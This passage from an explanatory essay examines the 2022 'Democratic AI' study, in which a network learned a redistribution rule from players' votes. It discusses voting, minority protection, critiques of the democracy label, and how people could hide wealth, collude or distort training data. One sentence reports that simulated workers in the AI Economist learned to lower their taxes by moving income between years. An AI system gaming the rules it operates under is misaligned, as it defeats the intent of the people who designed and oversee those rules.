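But if the total stays at 26.5 coins, a rule that pays 1, 8.5, 8.5 and 8.5 beats C by three votes to one, and a rule that pays 6, 10.25, 10.25 and 0 beats that one by the same margin. When the total is fixed, three players can always gain by taking from the fourth. HCRM, however, can't single out one of several tail players who contribute the same amount, because it treats players with equal endowments and contributions alike. And if it takes too much from the head player, the fund shrinks.

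### How strength of preference counts

The voting formula used to train HCRM made a virtual player's vote more certain when the difference in payouts was larger, so not every preference counted as a whole vote.

Suppose the amounts in the table are payouts per round, and all four players have endowments of 10 coins. Over 10 rounds, players 2, 3 and 4 each receive 5 coins more under A, which is half an endowment, but the formula still gives each of them a 33% chance of voting for B. Player 1 receives 90 coins more under B and is practically certain to vote for it. B's expected share of the four votes is therefore $1 + 3 \times 0.33$, or about 2, which is a tie. Counting preferences instead gives A a three-to-one win.

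A stronger preference makes a player more likely to vote for a rule, but that probability cannot exceed 1. If player 1 gained ten times as much, B would still have 2 expected votes.

In the real elections, each player cast one whole vote, and a lottery weighted by the votes chose the mechanism. This works more like drawing one of the four ballots at random than like a simple majority rule, which is what Tacchetti and colleagues call it. If A got three of the four votes, player 1 would earn 6.25 coins on average instead of 4 under strict majority rule, while each of the others would earn about 4.9 instead of 5. A lottery like this protects minorities somewhat on average, but not in any single draw.

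### Can the majority exploit a minority?

Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour the majority and harm minorities, a problem known as the tyranny of the majority. They argue that the risk is less serious in their game because they chose endowments to resemble real income distributions, in which the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged. For other uses, they suggest adding protections for minorities to the training objective, much as laws protect minorities in a democracy.

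The first part of the reply works only when the disadvantaged are the majority. The study's experiments never had three rich players and one poor one. Suppose three players started with 10 coins each and the fourth with 2, and everyone contributed everything. The libertarian rule would pay the rich players 16 coins each and the poor one 3.2, while the liberal egalitarian rule would pay everyone 12.8. If each player voted for the rule that paid them more, the poor player would lose three to one. Many disadvantaged groups, such as disabled people, are minorities, even though low earners may outnumber high earners in most countries.

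A rich minority in this game can also defend itself by withholding contributions. A head player who is paid badly can stop contributing, which reduces the whole group's earnings, as happened under the rational mechanism. A poor player with 2 coins among three players with 10 can withhold very little, so the majority could treat that player badly and lose almost nothing.

Adding protections to the objective could help, but someone has to choose them. Suppose the researchers required that nobody end a round with less than their endowment. If the endowments are 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins and everyone contributes everything, the liberal egalitarian rule leaves the head player with 8.8 coins. The requirement would therefore exclude that rule and protect the richest player. Rewarding the mechanism for raising the lowest payout would instead protect whoever receives least. Both could count as protecting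 a minority, but they can conflict.

Koster and colleagues wanted to spare AI researchers, who may be biased or unrepresentative, from having to choose an objective for each problem. But whenever researchers add a protection against the majority, they make part of that choice themselves. This doesn't defeat the proposal, since democracies also limit majorities, but those limits come from constitutions and courts that have their own claims to legitimacy. A protection that researchers wrote into a training objective would have no such claim unless the people it affects had approved it.

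### Is this democracy?

Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, object to the name Democratic AI. They consider such research potentially important and of high quality, but see this study as essentially experimental economics combined with machine learning. They argue that democracy involves more than finding the most popular policy.

The argument is based on several theories of democracy. Joseph Schumpeter saw democracy as a competition between leaders, in which the people elect a government and then let it govern. Robert Dahl stressed the role of organisations that represent different interests. In deliberative democracy, which builds on the work of Jürgen Habermas, people exchange arguments and may change their minds. Chantal Mouffe held that politics always involves conflicts over power and identity, and that people can't and shouldn't resolve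 all of them. An election among four strangers who have just played a game has hardly any of the features these theories describe.

For a study of fairness, the most serious omission is that the published procedure gives players no chance to discuss the mechanisms before they vote. A head player can't explain why they stopped contributing, and a tail player can't argue that giving 2 coins out of 2 is a bigger sacrifice than giving 5 out of 10. If such arguments would have changed people's votes, the researchers trained HCRM to satisfy preferences that voters would have dropped after discussion.

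Koster and colleagues say their results don't support "AI government", in which autonomous agents make policy without human intervention. They see Democratic AI as a research method for developing policies, and want elected representatives to remain in charge of implementing them.

That disclaimer addresses the fear that networks would replace politicians, but the name is still disputed. Sætra and colleagues argue that even a metaphorical use of "democratic" can mislead people who see the label without knowing the background. They also fear that companies with the data, computing power and expertise to run such systems will gain political power. Leaving the final decision to elected representatives only partly reduces this risk, since a company that develops the proposals already influences which options the representatives consider.

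By 2025, Tacchetti and colleagues, several of whom worked on the original study, had conceded much of the argument. They write that training on votes allows "only a limited version of democracy", which overlooks deliberation, institutions and representative leadership. They hope that language technology will help people reach agreement by discussing issues as well as voting.

In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, Sætra criticises the Habermas Machine, an AI system that writes statements intended to win agreement from people with different views. He argues that people who interact only with a machine are not deliberating, and that the system's developers measured agreement but not whether participants came to trust, respect or empathise with each other. A simpler remedy in the public investment game would be to let the four players talk to each other before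 they vote, and compare the results with those of groups that don't talk.

### Choosing the voters and the voting rule

Tacchetti and colleagues list several ways to improve on a vote among whoever happens to be on a crowdsourcing platform. Researchers could choose participants who have a stake in the decision, develop better voting rules, or use machine learning to help with sortition, the random selection of a representative group.

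One existing approach asks people affected by a system what it should take into account, then combines their answers with a rule such as the Borda count. Researchers have used it to design algorithms that distribute charitable donations and set priorities for kidney transplants. In a Borda count, voters rank the options, and each option gets more points the higher a voter ranks it. Suppose 100 people rank the three familiar rules, with 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second:

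| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | Strict egalitarian | Liberal egalitarian | Libertarian |
| 40 | Libertarian | Liberal egalitarian | Strict egalitarian |
| 15 | Liberal egalitarian | Libertarian | Strict egalitarian |

If only first choices count, the strict egalitarian rule wins with 45 votes, although the other 55 people rank it last. In a Borda count, the liberal egalitarian rule wins with 115 points, against 95 for the libertarian and 90 for the strict egalitarian rule. The Borda count favours options that most people can accept. But with only two options it always gives the same result as a majority vote, so it could have changed the 2022 elections only if players had tried and ranked at least three mechanisms.

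Tacchetti and colleagues point to mathematical results showing that every voting system either sometimes lets people gain by misreporting their preferences or has some other flaw, such as letting one person decide everything. Training on human data creates another opportunity for manipulation, because people who know that their choices will train a mechanism might play or vote differently to influence it. This is unlikely to matter when only a bonus of a few pounds is at stake, but it could matter a great deal for a real tax.

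Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, give a broader framework for judging such processes. They want democratic processes to help govern AI, including its development and alignment, but many of their questions also apply to a learned redistribution rule. They start with a minimal definition: a democratic process treats participants as equals in some way at an essential stage. The elections in the 2022 study meet this definition because each player had one vote and every vote changed the odds equally.

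The framework then separates how much power a process has from how good it is. At level 0, an authority such as a company or government decides alone. At level 1, a democratic process informs the decision. At level 2, the process produces a complete decision that the authority can amend or veto, and at level 3 the decision is binding. At level 4, set conditions trigger binding processes automatically. At level 5, the democratic system also decides when and how to use such processes.

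Under this framework, the players' votes were binding only in that they set the odds for four bonus rounds. The players had at most level 1 influence on the design of HCRM. The researchers chose the game, the objective and the rival mechanisms, and used the pilot data to inform their design. The role that Koster and colleagues envisage for the method in real policy is also level 1, because elected representatives could ignore its proposals.

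Giving the votes more power would be hard to justify without a better process. Ovadya and colleagues ask, among other things, whether participants represent the relevant population, understand the issue and deliberate about it, and whether outsiders can understand how the process reached its result. They warn that a process with serious weaknesses can bind people to a bad decision. The 2022 voters knew both mechanisms from experience, but they were given no description of either and did not discuss them, and nobody knows what population they represented.

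Experiments by AI companies are closer to this standard in some respects. Ovadya and colleagues describe Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, in which a roughly representative sample of the US public proposed and evaluated principles for an AI system to follow. Anthropic trained a research model on the principles and later used one of the principles in a model it released. This process is also roughly level 1, because Anthropic decided what to do with the results.

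A representative panel that deliberates is expensive, so it will usually be small. If 100 people vote independently, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, far too wide to detect a lead like HCRM's over the liberal egalitarian rule. A large online sample can measure such a lead, but its members can't easily deliberate. Researchers could therefore use both. The panel would decide what the mechanism should aim for, which minorities to protect and how to count the votes. Thousands of players from the population concerned would then play the games and cast the votes used to train and test it.

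## Would the results hold outside a small laboratory game?

Some of the results might hold, but the exact vote shares probably wouldn't. Koster and colleagues tested HCRM only in the public investment game, where strangers received their coins by chance, played for a few pounds, and couldn't leave or hide their money. Changing any of these conditions could change what people contribute and how they vote. People living under a real redistribution rule would have time to look for its weak points, and might object to a machine dividing their money.

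### What the game leaves out

In the game, a random draw decided who received 10 coins a round. Outside the laboratory, people have usually worked for at least part of their money, which affects how much of it others think they should keep. The spectators in the 60-country survey accepted far more inequality when productivity had caused it than when luck had. In *Ruled by robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2024) asked 506 people in the UK and Germany to divide the earnings of imaginary pairs. When one person had earned 100 tokens by counting zeros in a grid and the other had earned none, 76% let the earner keep all the tokens and 22% split them equally.

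HCRM and the liberal egalitarian rule both correct for differences in endowment. If head players had earned their 10 coins, more people would probably consider that correction unfair and vote for the libertarian rule. But tail players would still earn more with the correction, so the votes might change less than the behaviour of head players, who might stop contributing sooner.

Generosity costs little when the stakes are small. With endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins, if everyone contributes everything under the liberal egalitarian rule, the head player ends each round with 1.2 coins less than if they had kept everything. That difference is worth pennies in the game, but few people would overlook losing 12% of their salary. With more at stake, head players would probably cut their contributions sooner, and any rule that pays them badly would work less well.

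Short sessions may have favoured HCRM in groups with equal endowments, where it clearly beat the libertarian rule, which pays players in proportion to their contributions. If all four players have 10 coins and give everything, each gets 16 coins back under HCRM, the libertarian rule or the strict egalitarian rule of an equal split, so nobody has a financial reason to prefer one of them. HCRM's advantage must come from rounds in which some players keep coins for themselves. Contributions rose over the rounds under the libertarian rule in Experiment 1, so after 100 rounds instead of 10, players might hardly notice a difference between that rule and HCRM. Contributions fall under the strict egalitarian rule, so HCRM's lead over it would probably grow in a longer game.

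Players also received a new endowment every round, even when HCRM had just paid them almost nothing. If people could contribute only what they had left from earlier rounds, a harsh penalty might leave them with nothing to give and no way to recover. The proportional rule in the 2025 common-pool study shut players out permanently in this way.

Players could keep their coins, but kept coins didn't grow, and nobody could invest them outside the game. If players could leave and invest alone at the same growth factor of 1.6, the head player could turn 10 coins into 16, and each tail player could turn 4 into 6.4. The four players would then have 35.2 coins in total, the same as the whole fund when everyone contributes everything, so the libertarian rule would be the only one under which nobody gains by leaving.

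If money grows only when people pool it, the head player would have 10 coins after leaving, and each tail player would have 4. The mechanism can give each player that much and divide the remaining 13.2 coins in any way without making anyone better off leaving. A group can therefore sustain more redistribution when its richest members have worse alternatives, and in the game their only alternative was to keep coins that didn't grow.

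### Hidden wealth

Players could see one another's endowments, which were also available to the mechanism. Koster and colleagues cite earlier reports that unequal endowments affect contributions especially when people's attention is drawn to the inequality, so seeing the endowments could have made head players less generous. Hiding each player's endowment from the others might therefore raise contributions.

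Hiding endowments from the mechanism would be a more serious problem, because rewarding relative contributions requires information about how much each person could have given. In the table, the head player has 10 coins, the tail players have 4 each and give everything, and the liberal egalitarian rule uses the endowment the head player claims to have.

| Head player claims to have | Head player gives | Head player ends with | Each tail player ends with |
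|---|---|---|---|
| 10 coins | 10 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| 10 coins | 0 | 10 | 6.4 |
| 5 coins | 5 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| 1 coin | 1 | 14.2 | 5.2 |

A head player who claims to have 1 coin and gives it counts as having given everything, and receives a quarter of a fund that the others paid for. The tail players end up with less than they would have if the head player had openly given nothing. The libertarian rule doesn't have this weakness because it doesn't use endowments.

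HCRM would probably have the same problem, because it also pays broadly according to relative contributions. It might also respond unpredictably to a false claim. The head player had 10 coins in every game of HCRM's final training run, so a group that appeared to have 1, 4, 4 and 4 coins would be unlike anything it had trained on.

### Playing against a fixed rule

After training, the researchers froze HCRM, so the rule could not adapt if players found a way to exploit it. The players had only 10 rounds to find one and didn't know how the mechanism worked. People affected by a real rule would have years, and could pay experts to search for loopholes. They could also train a network to search, by having it play as one of the four players and rewarding it for its own earnings or for the damage it causes. Tacchetti and colleagues think such a network might well disrupt a learned mechanism significantly.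 They compare the problem to the slightly altered images that can fool image-recognition systems.

Steep payouts like HCRM's may be open to collusion. Suppose four players have 10 coins each under the made-up cubed rule, which divides the fund in proportion to the cubes of relative contributions. If all four give 5, everyone ends the round with 13 coins. Suppose instead that two of them secretly agree that one will give 10 coins and the other nothing, and that they will share the proceeds. The fund stays the same size, but the partner who gives 10 receives 80% of it. The pair ends up with 17.8 coins each, and the other two players with 8.2 each.

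The same trick gains nothing under the liberal egalitarian rule, because the partner who gives 10 receives what the two would have received together by giving 5 each. The cubed rule rewards one large contribution more than two medium ones, and HCRM, which pays little for giving less than about half, may do the same. Players in the 2022 study couldn't transfer coins to each other, so the study could not reveal this weakness.

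A mechanism with a memory can be gamed in other ways. The method by Zhang and colleagues infers people's hidden skills and preferences from their behaviour and adapts to them. Anyone who knows this has a reason to seem less skilled at first, in the hope of better treatment later. HCRM uses only the current round, so it can't be fooled in this way, but it also can't detect a suspicious pattern over several rounds.

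Tacchetti and colleagues report that the simulated workers in the AI Economist learned, without being taught, to lower their taxes by moving income from one tax year to another.

### Misbehaving to shape the rule

People can also influence a mechanism before it exists, by changing how they play the games that supply its training data. Tacchetti and colleagues point out that only mechanisms designed from human behaviour carry this risk.

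Suppose head players with 10 coins would contribute everything for any payout above 10, but in the pilot games they refuse to contribute unless they get at least 12. The virtual players learn to imitate this, and the mechanism learns to pay the head player 12 coins to keep the fund full. When everyone contributes everything, each tail player then receives about 7.7 coins instead of 8.4. A head player who turns down 11 coins loses 1 coin in that pilot round, but future head players gain almost 2 coins in every round under the finished rule.

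The players in the 2022 experiment had no reason to distort the data, because doing so would have helped only strangers. With a real tax, the people who supply the data might live under the resulting rules for years.

A few people might be able to distort the training data. Only 648 of the 4,809 pilot games had tail players with 2 or 4 coins, so misbehaviour in 65 games would affect a tenth of the data on very unequal groups. Retraining on new data, as HCMD-zero does, would help correct a mechanism's mistakes but would also give organised groups more chances to manipulate it.

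### What classical mechanism design can guarantee

Economists can sometimes prove that a mechanism is strategyproof, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences or circumstances, whatever others report. They can also sometimes prove that it is individually rational, meaning that an honest participant never ends up worse off than if they had stayed out. The second-price auction has both properties.

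Koster and colleagues offer no such proofs for HCRM. Its design guarantees that it pays out the whole fund and treats players with the same endowment and contribution alike. But it does not guarantee that a player who gives more will receive more, or that a player who contributes will end up with at least as much as they would have by keeping everything.

Classical guarantees also have limits. Tacchetti and colleagues explain that an auction that is both truthful and efficient generally has to leave some money with the auctioneer. The mechanism in the public investment game has to return all the money to the players, so a designer can't simply reuse such an auction's payment rule. A guarantee proved for a single round may also fail when the same people use the mechanism repeatedly. Tacchetti and colleagues describe simulations in which learning bidders colluded in repeated auctions, although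 less often in second-price auctions than in those where winners paid their own bids.

Networks can learn mechanisms with better guarantees. RegretNet, which Tacchetti and colleagues review, learns rules for who wins an auction and what they pay, and recovers the best design in cases where economists already know it. However, such methods usually penalise only the gains from lying that occur in training, so their guarantees are approximate.

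*Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation* (Dehghan, Stein and colleagues, 2026) presents a learned mechanism with an exact guarantee. It decides which tasks to accept on shared equipment, such as computers or charging stations for electric cars. Each task's owner reports how much the task is worth, how long it takes and what equipment it needs. The mechanism must accept or reject the task immediately, without knowing which tasks will arrive later.

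The guarantee has two parts. First, the network's structure ensures that reporting a higher value never reduces the chance of acceptance, and that reporting a longer duration or a greater need for equipment never increases it. This holds for every setting of the network's parameters, so training can't break it. Second, an accepted owner pays the lowest value the network would have accepted, with everything else unchanged.

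Suppose this lowest value is 6. An owner whose task is worth 8 pays 6 and gains 2, whether the owner reports 7, 8 or 100. An owner whose task is worth 5 could get in by claiming 7 but would pay 6 and lose 1. Understating the duration doesn't help either, because the owner would pay for a task the equipment doesn't finish.

In a simulated stream of tasks that need four kinds of equipment, the mechanism achieved 97.8% of an upper limit on the total value any method could reach, so removing the incentive to lie reduced performance only slightly in this simulation. An earlier strategyproof method with a simpler, linear rule achieved 93.8%, and first come, first served achieved 89.0%.

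The same technique could ensure that a redistribution network never pays a player less for contributing more, but it would not stop people from hiding their wealth. If a rule pays people more for the same contribution when they report a smaller endowment, they have a reason to understate their endowment. A designer who wants to correct for unequal endowments therefore has to check them independently, as tax authorities try to do, or accept some cheating.

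### Would people accept a machine that redistributes?

The players in the 2022 study didn't know that one of the referees was a trained network. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that players who knew might have preferred a human referee for that reason alone, but note that people often trust AI systems with tasks that seem too complex for humans.

Chugunova and Luhan tested this more directly, with a different algorithm. Participants earned tokens from a coin toss, from counting zeros, and from solving a puzzle that measures reasoning ability. The researchers paired them up, showed them what both had earned, and asked whether a human or an algorithm should redistribute the tokens. If the two disagreed, a random draw determined whose choice counted. The human was an uninvolved participant who received a fixed fee and instructions to be fair. The algorithm chose at random, with probabilities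 that matched the answers of the 506 people in the earlier survey. If 76% of them had left an unequal division alone, it did so with a probability of 76%.

Participants chose the algorithm in 733 of 1,152 cases, or 63.6%. The article's introduction gives "more than 64%", slightly more than its table shows. The journal Public Choice (2025) lists a later correction to the article. Only 192 players made these choices, six each, but even if each player counted only once, chance would rarely produce a majority this large.

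Fear of a biased human doesn't seem to explain the result. In some sessions, the human knew which of two paintings each player preferred, a trivial difference that can still lead people to favour their own group. Players chose the algorithm 63.9% of the time in those sessions and 63.3% in the others. People who had earned more than their partner through effort or talent were somewhat more likely to choose the human, but winning the coin toss made no clear difference.

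However, participants were slightly more satisfied with human decisions once they saw the results, even after the researchers accounted for how the tokens had been divided. This is relevant to the 2022 study because its players voted after experiencing both mechanisms. Labeling a mechanism as an algorithm might attract people at first but reduce its votes later.

Participants most disliked decisions that followed no consistent principle of fairness. The algorithm made such decisions 13% of the time, and humans 3%. The algorithm drew its decision separately for each source of income, so it could equalise what people had earned by effort but leave the winnings from a coin toss alone. According to a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition (2022), people considered a decision fair if it followed some fairness principle, even one they didn't hold themselves.

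HCRM always makes the same decision in the same situation, which should help players understand it. But Koster and colleagues say its policy doesn't fit any single philosophy of justice, and a player who gives 40% of an endowment and gets almost nothing back may not see a principle behind it.

The experiment may overstate how willing people are to trust machines with redistribution. Almost all participants were students, and they earned less than €9 on average. The researchers told them that the algorithm used the judgements of several hundred people, so some may have preferred the opinion of a crowd to that of one stranger. People could favour a mechanism trained on votes for a similar reason, but that reason would not apply to one trained only to maximise earnings.

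Surveys about other kinds of decisions give mixed results. Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025), in *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, asked nationally representative samples in six countries about ten decisions, most of them involving serious risks. A strong majority in every country preferred a human. In a survey described in Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers*, people chose an algorithm 52.2% of the time, and their choices depended strongly on its cost, speed and accuracy. People may be less willing to let a machine set someone's benefits than redistribute a few euros, because the risks are greater.

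Researchers could measure how much the label affects votes by repeating Experiment 4, in which HCRM won about 62% of the votes against trained human referees. They would tell only half of the groups which referee was the network, then compare the two halves' votes.

### Shared pools in a network

The 2022 groups had four members and one fund, but people outside the laboratory often belong to several overlapping groups. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* simulates this with networks of 50 individuals. Each individual has a pool shared with all direct neighbours, and also belongs to each neighbour's pool. Those who cooperate put resources into all their pools, which grow by up to 50%, and a mechanism then divides each pool among its members. Resources carry over from one step to the next, and anyone with too few can't cooperate.

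Equal sharing within each pool doesn't produce equality across the network. In a row of three people, A, B and C, B is a neighbour of both A and C. A and C each belong to two pools, and B belongs to three. If everyone puts 1 coin into each of their pools, and each pool grows by half and is split equally among its members, each person gains half a coin per pool. B therefore gains 1.5 coins, while A and C gain 1 each, because B has more connections.

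Even if everyone cooperates and each pool divides its resources equally, inequality is much greater in networks where a few individuals have many connections and most have few. The Gini coefficient in these networks is about 0.31 in theory and 0.28 in simulations, compared with about 0.05 in networks where everyone has a similar number of connections.

Free riding made cooperation collapse under equal sharing. Sharing in proportion to contributions kept only about half of the population cooperating and led to a Gini coefficient of about 0.65. Individuals who had stopped contributing ran out of resources and couldn't start again.

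The researchers trained a planner network to divide the pools to maximise average resources. In networks with a few highly connected individuals, almost everyone cooperated under this planner, and the Gini coefficient was about 0.3. Seven of eight training runs succeeded when the planner first imitated three simple rules, including the interpolating rule from the 2025 common-pool study. All eight runs without this imitation step failed.

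The planner did less well in longer simulations on new networks. On some types of network, cooperation eventually declined and inequality rose. The researchers distilled a simpler rule from the planner, and it did better. The rule mixes equal sharing, proportional sharing and leaving resources with the individual at the centre of the pool. The mix depends on how rich the pool's members are and how many connections the central individual has. For example, when the members are rich, the rule shares more equally in pools centred on highly connected individuals.

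All the individuals in this game are simulated, and no human judged the result. The individuals choose whether to cooperate by copying neighbours who earn more, and they have no views about fairness. If a neighbour earns 2 units more, an individual has an 88% chance of copying that neighbour's choice. The connections are also fixed, so a well-connected individual who loses out can't drop some neighbours or move to another network. The planner requires data on everyone's resources and connections, so it relies on full information even more than HCRM does.

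### Populations simulated by language models

Researchers can study larger populations without recruiting thousands of people by using language models as participants. TaxAgent, the 2025 tax study, uses them as workers, but it doesn't measure whether people approve of the taxes. Unlike HCRM's virtual players, language models could read an explanation of a rule, object to the rule and discuss it with others. They might also respond more sensibly than those players to a rule that nobody has experienced.

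But a planner that won the votes of language models would still need to be tested in an election among real people, as HCRM was. Language models may have been trained on accounts of the classic public goods experiments, so they could reproduce the published results without being able to predict how people would behave under a new rule.

Researchers could use the 2022 votes to test whether language models predict human votes better than HCRM's virtual players, which failed to predict how HCRM's vote share against the liberal egalitarian rule would vary with inequality. Because those votes are public, the models may have seen them in training. A fairer test would use a new mechanism and record the models' predictions before collecting the human votes.
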